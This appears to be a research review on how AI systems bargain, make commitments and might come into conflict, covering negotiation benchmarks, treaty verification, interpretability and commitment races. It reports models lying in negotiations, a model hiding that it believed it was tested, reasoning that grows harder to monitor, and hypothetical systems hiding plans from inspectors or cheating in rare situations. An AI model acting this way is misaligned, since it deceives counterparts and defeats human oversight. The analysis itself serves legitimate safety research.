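The final terms depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the two sides cared about. Cosentino and colleagues also made the models state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Their main experiments used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, so newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that bargaining well takes more than modelling the other side.

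An experiment with older models shows that bargaining skill doesn't always match general ability. For *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players knew how much each colour was worth to them but not what most colours were worth to the others. They proposed swaps one at a time, without talking, for nine turns. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to language models and to Bayesian agents, which were programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent lists the values the other players might place on the chips and rules out those that don't fit the players' choices.

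In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the attainable surplus and OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved 62%. Bayesian agents achieved up to 80% across the versions of the game. No method of bargaining with private information can guarantee 100%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is mainly of historical interest. But the Bayesian agents, which could only play this game, did better than both people and a general-purpose model. Qian and colleagues caution that they have no reason to expect the agents' behaviour to carry over to real negotiations.

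GPT-4o and the human players reached similar totals in different ways. People usually proposed swapping equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. This style avoids breakdowns, but a tougher bargainer could exploit it.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models already bargain well. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-5 negotiated against students who were finishing a business-school course in negotiation. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains from the deal. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with several terms, the students took 53.8%, but the difference from an even split was not statistically significant. The students had received extra coaching for this exercise, and GPT-5 had software that helped it plan and keep track of the talks.

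Zhu and colleagues also measured how much value two similar negotiators could create together. In another job negotiation, 23 pairs of students achieved 87% of the maximum joint surplus on average, two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80%. Yet GPT-5.4, a newer model than GPT-5, was one of the five models that fell far short of the maximum in AgenticPay. So the leading models can beat trained people at some kinds of bargaining while missing much of the available gain in others.

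*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides evidence of destructive capability. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

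That comparison may overstate the gap, because the negotiation studies used older models and GPT-6.2 Astra might bargain much better than they did. The results fit the claim that AI systems can become able to do damage before they can bargain reliably, but the results can't show which ability comes first in any one model.

### Stronger models find better deals and take more of the gains

If bargaining skill improves along with other abilities, the gap might close without special effort. The broadest test of this is *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. They varied the models' capability, the number of players (up to ten) and how far the players' interests conflicted. The models had to divide up items, negotiate a treaty or decide which shared projects to fund. The researchers measured capability by the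 models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, and by how much each model could reason before replying.

More capable models reached more efficient outcomes, so if the trend continues, the systems that can do the most damage will also tend to be the best at finding deals. But more capable models also took more from weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues found that play shifts from fair to exploitative within the range of today's leading models. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that results no longer improved steadily with capability when competition was intense.

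Differences in capability had a more stable effect in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. This is mildly encouraging, since a treaty is closer to what powerful AI systems would need. However, the Princeton thesis of the same name (2026), which describes a similar set of games, found some of the strongest signs of exploitation in its diplomatic game. It measured exploitation by comparing each player's result with a fair benchmark, such as the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

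An unequal deal can still avoid conflict, since the weaker side may do better by accepting it than by fighting. But hard bargaining makes it easier for a misjudgment to lead to conflict, as in the earlier case where A made a low offer and B turned out to be strong.

Exploitation could also make the weaker side less willing to negotiate. If that side expects to lose every negotiation, and expects the gap in skill to grow, it is in the same position as a declining power that does better by attacking early. So when capabilities are unequal, bargaining could become more efficient on average while the risk of war rises.

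How much an AI system gains from bargaining depends on more than its capability. In simulated supply-chain talks, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models created more value, but how that value was divided varied markedly depending on which company had made the model. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that newer models kept distinctive negotiating styles instead of converging on one rational approach, and that some consistently beat others. Two highly capable systems could therefore still have different ideas of what a reasonable offer is.

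### What low-stakes trading can show

Most of these experiments resemble shopping, where a failed negotiation does little harm. A buyer who walks away from a flat is no worse off, and the seller can't retaliate by damaging the buyer's current home. In a dispute between powerful AI systems, either side may be able to make the other's outside option much worse. The benchmarks therefore test whether models can find and divide gains, but provide little evidence about how models make or respond to threats.

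A failure rate that is tolerable in trade might also be disastrous in a larger dispute. When Zhu and colleagues had different models negotiate, the models reached deals between 78.9% and 96.5% of the time. Even at the best rate, 3.5% of negotiations failed. That figure doesn't apply directly to wars, because models might take more care if they knew that failure would be catastrophic. But good performance in a market is not enough to show that a system would avoid a rare and disastrous breakdown.

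Models may also behave differently when the penalties are larger. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models each play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Across 10,000 games, they multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Every model changed how often it cooperated, although in standard game theory this scaling makes no difference because the incentives stay in the same proportion. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, and it was much more cooperative at ordinary stakes than at tiny ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37% to 45%, while Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative as the stakes rose.

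The largest changes came at the smallest stakes, and moving from ordinary to very large penalties had no consistent effect. The stakes were also only numbers in a prompt, so the experiment can't show what a model would do if it believed that real lives were at risk. The results are still a reason not to assume that a model that cooperates at one level of stakes will cooperate at another. Crisis simulations are closer to the disputes in question, but their stakes aren't real either.

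AI systems may carry a habit of lying from low-stakes bargaining into high-stakes bargaining. Zhu and colleagues used language models to judge how often other models lied in negotiations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% when several terms were being negotiated but 50% when only the price was at issue. They suggest that haggling over a price leaves more room for claims the other side can't check, such as having a better offer from someone else. Claims about strength and willingness to fight can be just as hard to check. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the gains, so training that rewards only results could encourage lying.

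The agreeable style that Qian and colleagues saw in GPT-4o might not last in serious disputes, because an owner whose system kept making concessions would have good reason to replace it or instruct it to be tougher. Low rates of breakdown among accommodating models may therefore be a poor guide to how often bargaining would break down between systems tuned to win.

### Would anyone give weak bargainers this much power?

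The hair-trigger scenario requires leaders to trust AI systems with decisions that the systems handle badly, and it is hard to see why leaders would do so completely and irreversibly. A system capable enough to run a military should also be able to forecast the risk of a catastrophic war reasonably well, even if it can't prevent one, and a loyal system would share that forecast with its leaders. The great powers have also avoided nuclear war with each other, and only a handful of governments would need to reach an agreement to prevent the worst outcomes.

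This protection could fail in several ways. Leaders might see their AI systems outperform people at research, planning and cyber defence and conclude that the systems are also better at managing a crisis. Competition could push governments to deploy the systems before testing that assumption. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies in the past. Even if leaders kept the right to take back control, they might not want to use it during a war, when any pause could give the enemy a decisive advantage.

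Leaders might judge the systems correctly, but perhaps only if researchers have first built realistic simulations of disputes and tools for examining how AI systems reason about each other. If so, the objection depends on work that someone still has to do. Human supervision may prevent some mistakes, but only if supervisors can recognise bad bargaining advice.

Complete delegation to incompetent systems therefore seems unlikely, but a more limited version of the scenario is easier to believe. A system could advise leaders well on most matters but badly on threats, or it could control only cyber defences and still start an escalation. A system could also gain destructive power without anyone intending it. For example, a company might give an AI agent with strong programming skills access to computers for ordinary work, and the same skills and access could let the agent damage a rival's network.

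## Why the means of making and checking commitments may not be built in time

Two AI systems that can badly damage each other could both gain from a treaty, but only if each can check what the other has committed to. The tools for this mostly don't exist yet. Building them takes researchers and computing power that each system, or its owner, could use to get stronger instead.

### What the two sides would have to build

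Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways AI systems might make credible commitments, meaning promises or threats that others have good reason to believe. Leskelä asks whether each method would work for many kinds of commitment and many kinds of AI system, and whether the deals it made possible would be worth the resources it used. No method clearly passes all three tests.

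Early writers on AI safety often imagined that AI systems would read each other's source code. Someone would have to build a system whose workings a rival could follow. The rival would then have to verify that the code it read was the code actually running, and predict from it what the system would do. But systems that learn their abilities in training may end up as opaque to each other as human brains are. Leskelä thinks they might later redesign themselves to be more readable, because trust would bring them more trade. If so, early systems would be bad at making commitments even if they were superhuman at most other things. A system could also cheat by starting a hidden plan before making itself readable.

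The inspectable copies that Clifton and colleagues propose could also protect secrets, if the copies examined each other and sent back only the information needed for a deal. This requires a secure place for the copies to meet, from which nothing else can leak. Each side must also verify that the other's copy matches the original and doesn't behave differently because it is being inspected.

The systems could also hand control to successors that are easier to inspect, or to a joint successor bound to their treaty. With a joint successor, both sides must be able to verify that its goal is to carry out the treaty, and must check that neither has kept back weapons or computing power that the successor doesn't control.

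A more modest option is to appoint a delegate with different incentives. Leskelä's example is a manager whose job is to keep a company in the market regardless of profit. Rivals can expect such a manager to resist threats that would sway an owner who cared about profit. If the delegate were an AI, the other side would need to be able to watch its training and verify that nobody could overrule it afterwards.

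Third parties can judge promises or enforce them. Leskelä describes an arbitrator that only judges whether a commitment is sincere. The parties would build it together, so that none of them could secretly bias it, and give it far more computing power than any of them. It would have to keep growing as they grew, and the deals it made possible might not justify the resources it required. Even a large advantage might not be enough, since biologists still can't predict the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. An arbitrator may do better because it could see every parameter of an AI model, whereas biologists know how the worm's neurons are connected but not how strong each connection is.

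Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) goes further and describes a scenario in which the United States and China create an impartial military force, controlled by AI systems that are bound to enforce a treaty. Normally, the struggle to capture such a force would become the most important contest in the world. The essay argues that jointly designed AI controllers could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. This again depends on being able to determine an AI system's motives.

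Networks of trust require less work. If AI system A can read B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of their history together, A and C can make deals through B. But A has to verify that B is both honest and a good judge of C, and these links exist only where history or design happens to have created them.

Automatic commitment devices work because they are simple. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch a nuclear strike on sensor readings alone. The other side must verify what triggers such a device and that its owner can't switch it off. Monnot and Passerat-Palmbach (2023) describe a modern version, commitment devices based on cryptography. People already use these to coordinate trading programs whose opponents could gain millions or even billions of dollars by cheating. They work well for moving digital money, but they can't carry out a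 promise not to build a weapon in the same way. Simple devices also handle surprises badly, and false alarms in nuclear warning systems have nearly caused launches.

Two rivals could agree to limit the computing power they use for training and fit their chips with devices that record what the chips do. These hardware checks don't require anyone to understand an AI system's mind, but someone would have to design the devices, make them hard to tamper with and install them in every large data centre. Each side would also have to verify that its rival's records were genuine and that the rival had no unrecorded chips elsewhere. Satellites and on-site inspectors did a similar job for the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Such checks suit a promise to grow slowly, but they can't show how a system would act in a crisis.

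Reputation requires less to be built than other means of commitment, because a party that expects to make many more deals already has a reason to keep its word. Leskelä warns that reputation is weakest when the stakes are highest. If the stakes keep rising, even a treacherous system will be honest while they are low, then cheat when one betrayal could eliminate its rivals, since it would have no future partners to worry about.

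### Building or racing

Clifton and colleagues consider systems that can't read each other but could design successors that would be easier to read. If that work is difficult and slow, a system that takes it on may fall dangerously far behind. They think this is most plausible early in a multipolar takeoff.

A game with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. A and B each choose either to build the means of making and checking commitments or to race for more power. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

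| | B builds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.30, 0.45 |
| **A races** | 0.45, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.40 |

If both sides build the means of making and checking commitments, they can make a reliable deal and lose almost nothing. If both race instead, they stay equal but risk a damaging fight. If only one side builds them, it falls behind and the other gains from being ahead.

Let *r* be A's estimate of the chance that B builds. Building gives A an average of 0.48*r* + 0.30(1 − *r*), and racing gives it 0.45*r* + 0.40(1 − *r*). Building is better only if 0.13*r* > 0.10, so *r* has to be above about 0.77. A races if it thinks B is 70% likely to build, and B races if it has the same doubts about A. Both then end up with 0.40, although neither wanted to take advantage of the other.

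Now suppose that racing against a builder gives a payoff of 0.52 instead of 0.45. Racing is then better whatever the other side does. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and A would race even if it were certain that B would build.

The order of moves also matters. In the first version, if B can see that A has started to build, B builds as well, because doing so gives it 0.48 rather than 0.45. A can foresee this, so A can safely go first. In the second version, B would race even after seeing A build. Building together would remove the danger of being the only builder, but each side could still race with whatever resources it kept out of the joint project.

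### What makes building more or less costly

An AI system that stops growing to make itself more transparent falls further behind the longer the work takes and the faster its rival grows. Suppose A and B are equally strong, each side's chance of winning a fight is proportional to its strength, and A stops growing for six weeks to do this work while B continues to grow. If B's strength doubles every twelve weeks, A's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 41%. If it doubles every six weeks, A's chance falls to 33%, and if it doubles every three weeks, to 20%. A's chance would fall less if it used only part of its resources for transparency and kept growing with the rest.

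Faster AI progress need not make it harder to build the means of making and checking commitments in time, if it speeds up that work too. AI systems that accelerate capabilities research could also accelerate transparency research. If both went five times as fast, transparency research would fall behind by the same amount as before. But some steps are hard to speed up, such as making and installing new chips or persuading a government to let inspectors in.

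Building the means to make and check commitments is safer with a large lead. If A is eight times as strong as B and B doubles its strength while A builds, A's chance of winning falls from 89% to 80%. Between equals, the same delay lowers the builder's chance from 50% to 33%. So the delay is most dangerous in a close race, where a reliable treaty would also be especially valuable. A leader with a very large lead can take the time to build but has less need of a treaty.

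Racing now can also make the means of making and checking commitments harder to build later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* lists routes to a war that no owner would endorse. In one, AI systems lock in designs that can't solve the problems of secrecy and commitment, and later agents can't undo the decision. For example, if a company puts an opaque system in charge of designing the next one, every later system may depend on parts nobody can inspect.

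### How long building might take

Builders can bind a successor to a treaty only if they know how to give an AI system a goal and confirm that it has it. This is much the same problem as alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems helping. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small.

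Developers' leads over their rivals are much shorter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Lifland is right, no developer could finish this work alone before its rivals catch up.

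A treaty may not need that much certainty. Suppose a deal is worth 0.5 to each side if both keep to it and 0.1 to a side that is cheated, while a fight is worth 0.3 to each. Even with a 10% chance of being cheated, a side can expect 0.46 from the deal, which is more than it would get from fighting. But that figure holds only if the risk is about 10%, and judging the risk requires some ability to see inside the other system.

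Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is the research closest to what inspectors would need. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how these networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a substantial shift over the previous year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported a similar turn at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. These decisions suggest that two of the best-placed teams don't expect a full explanation soon enough to rely on, though they don't prove that one is impossible.

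Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers have made progress in translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together, one to turn the numbers inside a network into a written description and the other to recover the numbers from that description. A more accurate recovery means that the description preserved more information. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative as it went on.

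Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An inspectable copy could do the same, so being able to detect this is useful. But Anthropic was examining its own model, and a rival's inspectors would have to deal with a system whose owner might have trained it to mislead them.

Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding networks directly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that individual neurons in language models have functions that people can describe briefly and predict. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. In one type of image model, ordinary design improvements raised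 the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99% to 100%. Both works come from Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the result.

Even if Cammarata is right, inspectors who can interpret a system's decisions can't necessarily predict or verify what it will do in a particular negotiation, as Leskelä points out. Knowing what each neuron does might help inspectors find a hidden plan, but they would still have to work out how billions of parts would act together in a crisis that had never happened.

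### Anthropic's six-week delay

Developers do sometimes accept delays for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had forced the decision, and Amodei called the delay very substantial for such a close race.

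The real sacrifice was probably much smaller than six weeks. Lifland's group estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The group also estimates that if Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research throughout a takeoff, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. In the game above, a builder that can keep most of its research going would get more than 0.30 when it builds alone.

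The case is also a loose analogy. Anthropic was protecting its model rather than preparing for a treaty with a rival, and better security makes a model harder for outsiders to inspect. A closer parallel is Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Amodei says it made voluntarily and without waiting for others. Such evaluators could become third parties that rivals trust.

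Amodei argues that good practices spread because companies become much more interested in a practice when recruits who turned them down say they chose Anthropic for it. This resembles the version of the game in which B sees A build and follows. But Amodei also regards a general pause as infeasible and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so his willingness to slow down has limits.

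Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic down. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Rivals have no direct way to check, so for now they have to rely on that sort of reassurance.

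### How partial credibility can make threats worse

Partly building the means of making and checking commitments can be worse than not building them at all. Clifton and colleagues warn that small improvements in credibility could encourage parties to make more threats, and so increase the total losses from conflict. They say some unpublished modelling by the Center on Long-Term Risk supports this.

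Suppose A demands 0.2 from B and sets up a device that attacks if B refuses. If the device attacks, A loses 0.3. B loses 0.5 if it is vulnerable and 0.25 if it is well protected, and A thinks the two are equally likely. Both sides know how reliable the device is.

- If the device works 30% of the time, even a vulnerable B refuses, because it expects to lose only 0.15. The threat would cost A 0.09 on average, so A doesn't make it.
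- If it works 50% of the time, a vulnerable B gives way and a protected B refuses. A gains 0.025 on average, so it makes the threat, and an attack follows 25% of the time.
- If it works 90% of the time, both kinds of B give way and no attack takes place.

Making the device more reliable first creates a risk of war and then removes it, though only by making extortion work every time.

Leskelä offers some reassurance by noting that many ways of verifying a commitment need the other side's help. The target of a threat has little reason to help verify it and can refuse to inspect anything, whereas both parties to a mutually beneficial deal want the inspection to succeed. But simple automatic devices don't need the target's cooperation, and they are better suited to destructive threats than to complicated treaties. They are also easier to build than a readable AI system. Credible threats may therefore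 arrive before credible promises, and a system that stopped work on transparency halfway might be able to make credible threats but not credible promises.

### Limits that more time would not remove

Some problems might remain even if nobody were in a hurry. Clifton and colleagues imagine advanced AI civilisations in the far future whose willingness to fight depends on too many factors to summarise. Others might be able to find out what such a civilisation would do only by running resource-intensive simulations of it in many different situations. Even then, they might find it hard to confirm that the civilisation had revealed its true information.

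The time needed to simulate a system in every possible situation grows very quickly with the number of facts its decision depends on. If the decision depends on 40 yes-or-no facts, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and an inspector that simulated a million a second would finish in 13 days. With 60 such facts, it would need more than 36,000 years. Growing more powerful may not help the inspector, because the system it is inspecting may be growing more complicated at the same time.

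Inspectors could test a random sample of situations instead. If a system keeps its promise in 3,000 randomly chosen situations, inspectors can be about 95% confident that it would break the promise in fewer than one in a thousand. That may be good enough for an honest system, but a dishonest one could be designed to cheat in a single rare situation and then wait for that situation or bring it about. The parties might avoid this problem by designing simpler successors, as long as simplicity didn't make the successors much weaker.

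### Deals that are easiest to make early

Waiting for better tools also risks losing deals that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought gives the example of two great powers that each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will eventually gain a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Each is equally likely to win.

Suppose each power cares equally about every tenfold increase in its resources. The gamble is then worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is a hundred times 1 and 10,000 is a hundred times 100. A deal that gives each side 5,000 is much better for both. Both sides still prefer an even split to the gamble as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

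If one side's chance rises to 95%, it will insist on at least 6,310 units. The other side would still accept almost anything, so a deal is possible but will probably be much less equal. Once it is clear which side will win, that side has no selfish reason to share. Forethought concludes that the expected gain from a deal shrinks as the two sides learn more, and that major powers should consider sharing resources while the winner is still uncertain.

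The winner has to keep the promise after learning that it has won, which is another form of the commitment problem that shifting power creates. The best time to sign such a deal is before anyone has tested the tools needed to enforce it. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of methods would work, including AI systems that hold their own side to the treaty, but it admits that human leaders may find these methods too strange to trust.

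The two powers could grow in proportion, so that neither can win with a single betrayal and each can punish small violations. But they would have to see each other's growth clearly, and a decisive technology might be easy to develop in secret. They could also sign a shorter agreement and renegotiate it later, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years. This reduces the danger of a permanent mistake. However, a side that is stronger when the agreement expires will demand better terms, and both sides may start racing again as that date approaches.

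## How early commitments lead to incompatible demands

An AI system that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to a demand, and it gains most by doing so before its rival does.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why giving up options can help a bargainer. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants it for $16,000. The buyer can announce that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave the buyer $2,000 worse off than not buying. If the seller can see the bet and would rather have $16,000 than the house, the buyer gets it for that price.

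Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. If both sides know each other's limits, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. But if they bargain by post, each is bound on signing a letter, while the other learns of it only on delivery. The buyer may sign a letter offering at most $16,000 when the seller's letter demanding at least $19,000 is already on its way. The sale then falls through, although both would have gained from it.

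Schelling also pointed out that a negotiator can benefit from being unable to receive messages. No commitment can deter such a negotiator, so a rival who knows this has to be the one to hold back.

People can often get out of such commitments. The seller of the house could find the third party and pay for the buyer's release from the bet. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models negotiators who can back down if they accept a penalty for doing so. Negotiators who are familiar with each other agree at once, although the model also has equilibria in which agreement is delayed. AI systems may be less able to back down if they can make a commitment permanent by changing their own code.

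### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation would suffer too much. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does. Each therefore wants to commit first, which leads to a commitment race.

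An agent commits "first" here if it does so before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. Two agents can both do this, like drivers in Chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

The race also discourages agents from thinking before they commit. Both would gain if they first learned more about the world and each other, but each gains individually by committing sooner. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she couldn't bind herself to it. An early AI system might understand strategy about as well as she did but be able to make its threats binding.

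In Kokotajlo's main example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

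The two standards can produce very different splits. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, B can use only 50 of them, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution gives each side 50, because that maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because A can use twice as much as B. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B to the Nash standard, A insists on 67 units and B on 50, which is more than the 100 available, and each regards the other as the bully. If the standards were swapped, A would claim 50 and B 33, and their demands would be compatible.

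Kokotajlo argues that even a system clever enough to be dangerous might not avoid this problem. The wish to commit early may push agents to do so before they are wise enough, and even systems wiser than people could make mistakes nobody has anticipated. He answers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people by arguing that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against and may care less about their reputations. But he doesn't think disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

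His argument also applies most directly to a narrow kind of agent, one that ignores how a situation came about. Someone who refuses on principle to pay a blackmailer does consider this, so a threat is less likely to work on them. How severe commitment races would be depends partly on how many AI systems respond to threats in the same way.

### When both sides demand 60

A small game shows how two careful agents can end up with incompatible commitments. A and B are dividing 100 units, and each must commit to demanding 60 or 40 without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 40, they split the units evenly. If both demand 60, they fight, and each ends up with 10. A's result comes first in each cell.

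| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

If B could see that A had already committed to 60, B would accept 40 because the alternative is 10, so A would gain by going first. If B can't see the commitment, A has to guess what B will demand. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B demands 60. A's expected payoff is 60(1 − *p*) + 10*p* from the high demand and 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p* from the low one, so the high demand is better if *p* is below 0.25.

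Suppose A and B both put this chance at 0.2. The high demand is then worth 50 on average and the low one 48, so both demand 60 and each gets 10.

Each choice was reasonable when it was made. A and B each accepted what it believed was a 20% risk of a fight in return for a slightly better average result. The outcome was terrible, because either could have had 40 by making the low demand, and together they could have had 50 each. Their arithmetic was correct, but both underestimated that risk. The mistake is easy to make, because whatever led A to expect caution from B also made A bold, and B may have reasoned the same way.

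DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), explains why agents might commit before finding out what the other side wants. A party that waits until it knows the other's demand has lost its chance to influence that demand with a commitment of its own.

Agents have less reason to make the high demand when a fight would be worse. If each side lost 100 units in a fight instead of ending up with 10, the high demand would make sense only when *p* was below about 0.07. If each side ended up with 30, the threshold would rise to 0.5. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because they are riskier than fair ones, which a wider range of agents will accept. But he doubts anyone can be confident that every AI system would find the risk too great, since some may have unusual values or be very sure that others will give way.

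### Bargaining before and after time T

While agents in the 60–40 game can only pick a number, each agent in DiGiovanni's 2026 model bargains through a program, a full procedure that can respond to the other agent's program. For example, A's program might demand everything if it can prove that B's program would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if they disagree.

The model splits the interaction at time T, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. After T, the programs bargain, credibly reporting their demands and what each agent will do if talks fail. The agents then divide the resource if the demands are compatible and turn to their outside options if not.

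The agents make their important choices before T. At any point, an agent can commit itself further, open or close an information channel, or prepare.

A commitment made at this stage can be partial. An agent might rule out accepting less than half, leave its remaining decisions to a successor, or adopt a particular decision theory (a general rule for choosing between actions). This lets it secure something early and postpone the rest until it has thought more or can make more sophisticated commitments. But if A and B have each ruled out accepting less than 55 units out of 100, their partial commitments already conflict, and no program either chooses later can bring them to an agreement.

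An information channel, such as a server that both sides trust, lets an agent learn whether the other has committed. An agent can benefit from closing its channel for the same reason that Schelling's negotiator benefits from being out of reach. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet credibly commit to it. In the meantime, B might commit to a high demand that is incompatible with A's program, but only if B expects the commitment to affect A's choice. So A closes its channel until its own program is ready, which is dangerous because B may be doing the same.

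Preparing covers everything else, including thinking about strategy and developing new ways to make or check commitments.

Suppose A closes its channel on day 1 and spends a month working on a program that accepts an even split but fights anyone who demands more. B closes its channel on day 5 and commits to 60 on day 20, because it expects A to be flexible. A's program is ready on day 30, both agents reopen their channels, and time T arrives. A is committed to getting at least 50 and B to getting at least 60, so their demands add up to 110. By then, neither agent can respond to what it has learned unless its program already allows for it.

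The model includes only two agents, so reputation can have little effect, and it leaves out the choices of human developers. For instance, a developer could train a system to keep its communication channels open or forbid it to make binding demands without approval.

### Trying to avoid a clash

Programs can respond to each other. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, a follow-up to the model, examines three ways capable agents might try to use this to make sure their demands are always compatible.

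B could find out what A's program demands before choosing its own. But A can add a clause that demands more from anyone who looks, and it has good reason to, because an agent that looks first probably plans to adapt to what it finds. In the 60–40 game, B would then get 40 if it looked. If B doesn't look, and still puts the chance of a high demand at 0.2, it can expect 50 from demanding 60 and 48 from demanding 40, both more than 40, so it may prefer not to look. If A can't write such a clause, it can watch the server and lock in a high demand once B has looked.

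**Lowering one's demand if the demands clash.** B could choose blindly but use a program that starts at 60, checks whether this is compatible with A's demand and drops to 40 if it isn't. This runs into the same difficulty, because A can write a program that demands more from any program with such a fallback. If A would otherwise have demanded 40, it now demands 60, and the fallback has lowered B's share. B therefore leaves the fallback out if it is willing to risk a clash. Programs that renegotiate after a clash without simply giving way can avoid this problem.

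**Relying on both sides to reason alike.** If A and B are certain to make the same choice, they can only end up with 50 each or 10 each, so both make the low demand without needing to communicate. Each treats its own decision as settling the other's, or at least as strong evidence of it. This reasoning is called acausal because neither choice causes the other.

This third approach looks promising in the 60–40 game. Suppose A thinks there is a chance *s* that B's choice will match its own and that B will otherwise make the low demand. The high demand is worth 60 − 50*s* to A, and the low one is worth 50, so A gains nothing by making the high demand if *s* is at least one in five. If the possible demands were 90 and 10 instead, *s* would have to be at least one in two.

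DiGiovanni objects that agents may not be alike in the way that matters, because two agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure, the whole process that leads from evidence to a choice. They may describe the problem differently, pay attention to different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have different evidence when they commit.

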